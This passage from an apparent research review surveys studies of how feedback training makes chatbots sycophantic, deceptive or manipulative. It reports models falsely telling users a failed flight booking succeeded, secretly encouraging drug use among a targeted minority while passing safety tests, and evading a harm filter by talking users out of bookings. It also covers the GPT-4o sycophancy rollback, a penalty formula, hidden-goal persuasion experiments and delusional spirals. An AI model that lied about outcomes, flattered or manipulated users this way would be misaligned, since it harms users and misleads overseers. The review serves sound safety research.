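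Wen and colleagues replied that the missing information was part of the design, because real evaluators often can't check everything. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, since belief modelling is meant for cases where evaluators can't check an answer. It is a weaker defence of cutting passages that the model itself had to read, because a model that can't find the right answer can only learn to sound right. The human judgements are still good evidence that these models became more misleading, but we can't tell from them whether a model that could have learned to answer correctly would also have become more misleading.

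The replication paper accepts that training on feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It says that this has caused problems in real products, but through ratings from users rather than from paid annotators.

### Training on users' ratings

A chatbot usually has no information about the annotators who will judge it, but a conversation can reveal a lot about the user. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when the user also provides the rating. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round, training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

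In one setting, a user asks the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool fails. The user cannot see the failure and tends to give a bad rating if the chatbot mentions it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. This resembles the CUDA example, in which an agent earns more approval by hiding an error from the evaluator.

In a second setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage them. In a third, it learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme. Neither strategy requires the chatbot to change users' beliefs, because they already wanted to hear what it told them.

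Most real users would presumably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a group of users in which only 2% did. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change.

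Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, with limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, which the filter often missed.

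Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users so that harmful replies would earn better ratings. The experiment therefore shows that training can find harmful strategies when users reward them, but not how many real users would do so. The researchers argue that even a small minority would be enough for training to find these strategies. They found similar behaviour in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are still small by today's standards.

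### An update that users liked

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

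The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal and changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI had found each change beneficial when tested separately, but believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

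Users' approval also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update, because a small group had tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. If users prefer agreeable replies, a trial that measures what they like will not reveal that training has made a model too agreeable.

Unlike the simulations, this case involves real users and a widely used product. But OpenAI made several changes at once and describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The company's account also does not cover whether the model changed what users believed.

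### How training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on a learned reward makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. They start from an idealised form of RLHF, which raises the reward without moving the model too far from its starting point. The probability of each reply after training is then

P_after(reply) ∝ P_before(reply) × e^(t × r)

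where r is the reply's reward and t is how strongly training favours high rewards.

Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained model agrees 20% of the time and otherwise corrects them. If agreeing earns a reward of 1 and correcting earns 0, training with t = 1 raises the rate of agreement to 40%, and training with t = 2 raises it to 65%. If the untrained model had almost never agreed, the same training would have had little effect.

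Weak training makes agreement more common if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections, and less common if they have a lower one. Strong training depends more on the best-scoring replies. For example, 90% of the agreeing replies might have a reward of −1 and the other 10% a reward of 5, giving an average of −0.4, while corrections still have a reward of 0. Weak training with t = 0.1 then makes agreement slightly less common, but strong training with t = 1 raises it to 79%.

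The rewards come from people's comparisons. If the standard choice formula holds, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that a rater prefers an agreeing reply to a correction. The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Raters can favour agreement in most pairs and still teach the model to correct people. If they choose agreement 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds is slightly negative, so corrections get a higher reward on average.

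Shapira and colleagues used publicly available reward models to compare the rewards for agreeing with a user's mistaken belief and for correcting it. They added such a belief to factual questions and generated 64 replies of each kind per question. Agreement had the higher average reward for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, so correction scored higher on most of them.

They next had a program generate several replies to each question and return the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the program agreed with users more often on questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on questions where corrections did. This supports the prediction about the direction of the change and suggests that RLHF can make a model more sycophantic on some questions and less on others.

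Raters may favour a reply that agrees with a user's false belief for at least two reasons. They may share the belief, or they may know it is false but find the reply more supportive. A system with a human belief model could correct for the first reason by treating the rating as approval of an answer the rater thought was true. The model would not help with the second, because those raters are not mistaken. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that training produces more sycophancy when the person who writes a prompt also rates the replies, because this person is more likely to hold the belief expressed in the prompt.

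### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every reply that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

penalty = log(m₁ / m₀) / t

Here m₁ is the average of e^(t × r) over agreeing replies before training, and m₀ is the same average over correcting replies. If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed. In the first example it gives exactly 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing replies and keeps the rate of agreement at 20%. In the second example, with t = 1, it gives about 2.7. This penalty changes the outcome of ordinary RLHF less than any other way of preventing an increase in agreement.

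The penalty does not remove the sycophancy the model started with. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, which is hard when a reply only hints that the user is right, and the model may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. Above all, the penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so someone has to know which beliefs are false. Developers can identify false beliefs on questions with established answers, but not on questions they cannot check.

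The researchers did not test the penalty in training. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement score from the reward and got less sycophantic replies by selecting the highest-scoring ones.

### Chatbots instructed to persuade

Other experiments measure how much chatbots can change people's beliefs when researchers instruct the chatbots to pursue a hidden goal. The results are not evidence that training on feedback leads chatbots to persuade people, because the persuasion comes from the instructions.

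In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their opinion of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. They then talked to the chatbot or read a set of cards, and answered again. The cards also favoured one side, so the study compared two forms of one-sided information.

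Both versions of the chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal. The researchers told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. They did not tell the other to manipulate people, and they told it not to deceive people or invent facts.

In the policy and finance tasks, both versions influenced people more than the cards did. The two versions did about equally well, except that the manipulative version was better at strengthening beliefs in the finance task. In the health task, the version without manipulative instructions did no better than the cards, and was less likely than the cards to strengthen a view people already held or leaned towards. The manipulative version was better than both the other version and the cards at making people switch sides.

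The weak result in health may be due more to the health cards than to the chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues note that the cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group. People also found the chatbot more repetitive and less helpful on health, which may have been a side effect of its safety training.

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% for the other version, but the additional manipulation brought no detectable gain. Participants changed their minds less in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups or made participants doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot may have appealed to fear or guilt when someone was already resisting.

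### Detecting tactics and predicting beliefs

In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more everyday requests for advice. In their experiment, PUPPET, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o questions such as whether to start investing. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden goal, which was either harmful, such as selling something, or good for the user. In some it also had a profile of the person. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

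Shen and colleagues then applied existing methods for detecting manipulation and judging persuasion to the conversations. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with how much people's ratings changed, and that correlation was weak, at 0.14. The correlations for the other eight were between −0.05 and 0.04.

Either manipulative tactics are only weakly related to how much people change their minds, or the methods are bad at finding the tactics. The second explanation is plausible. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), two researchers labelled the tactics in 100 chatbot replies and agreed only moderately. A language model's labels agreed with theirs little better than chance.

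Shen and colleagues also tested whether four language models could predict the change in belief. Each model received the conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, and had to predict the second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. Adding people's demographic details and personality scores did not consistently improve the predictions.

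A human belief model would have to make this sort of estimate if a system could talk to its evaluators. A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between people. The best model's typical error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone. The models' inputs also included each person's initial belief, which developers usually don't know.

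### Telling people about the manipulation

Smith and colleagues tested whether warnings could protect people during a conversation. They had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, such as steering them towards risky investments. About half saw only the conversation. The others also saw a warning after the chatbot's third reply, along with labels that described its tactics and possible goal.

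On a 100-point scale, people without the labels moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with the labels. The difference was about 12 points, with a 95% interval of 8 to 16. Both groups became about 11 points more confident in their answers.

The 15.3 points may overstate the chatbot's influence. Participants could choose only from the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. Random assignment makes this equally likely in both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them. But people who have just read that a chatbot is manipulating them may be reluctant to admit that it changed their minds.

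The labels were accurate because the chatbot recorded which tactic it planned to use before writing each reply. A real product could not rely on such a record, and the researchers had tried and failed to identify tactics from the text alone. Their result shows what accurate labels could achieve if someone found a way to produce them.

People who saw the labels also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.0 without the labels) and rated its advice as less accurate and more biased. The chatbot had the same instructions in both groups, so people's beliefs about a system's aims probably affect the feedback they give it. However, the conversations differed between the groups, because people who saw the labels could argue back and the chatbot pushed less when they did.

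### Spirals of agreement

A chatbot's agreement can also strengthen a user's beliefs within a conversation, without further training. The user suggests an idea, the chatbot supports it, and the user becomes more confident and says something bolder. In the worst cases, which some call delusional spiralling, people become dangerously sure of outlandish ideas.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, studied this with a mathematical model and simulations. Their simulated user updates beliefs perfectly by Bayes' rule but is still vulnerable to delusional spiralling, partly because the chatbot is sycophantic. The problem persists even if the chatbot never makes false claims, and even if the user knows it may be sycophantic.

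A made-up example shows how true statements alone can mislead a rational person. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being true. Each of many relevant facts is 1.5 times as likely to support the idea if it is true as if it is false. The chatbot mentions only supporting facts, but the user thinks it picks facts at random. After five of them, the user should put the probability at 88%, even if most of the omitted facts count against the idea.

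*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines logs of real conversations that went badly. In these logs, chatbots attributed great significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5% of messages. They often restated what the user had said, extended it and added that it had important implications. They sometimes dismissed evidence against it. The logs cannot show how common such conversations are, whether the chatbot's agreement caused the delusions, or how much of the flattery came from training on feedback.

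### From training to beliefs and back to feedback

Alignment researchers worry about a process in which training on people's ratings teaches a system to change those people's beliefs, the changed beliefs lead to better ratings, and further training reinforces the behaviour.

The closest example is the fourth setting used by Williams and colleagues, in which a simulated user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asks the chatbot for advice. If the user tries it, they have a good experience and give the chatbot better ratings later in the conversation. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and users then chose the harmful option much more often, which improved the feedback.

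But these users were language models, and the researchers did not measure their beliefs separately from their choices. They had decided in advance that the harmful option would lead to a good experience, which they admit is unrealistic. They also tried longer conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

*RLHS* included real people in its shopping experiment only after training, and did not use their ratings for further training. Until they learned what they had bought, these shoppers rated the misleading chatbot about as highly as the more honest one, so misleading them did not clearly raise its ratings.

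None of the human studies described here follows the whole process. To study it, researchers could train one chatbot on users' ratings and another on checked answers, then randomly assign people to one of the two. They would measure people's beliefs before and after each conversation, collect ratings, and use those ratings in the next round of training. Williams and colleagues say that repeated rounds with real users would be very expensive, and might be unethical in settings such as therapy. It would be safer to start with a study in which people shop for imaginary products.
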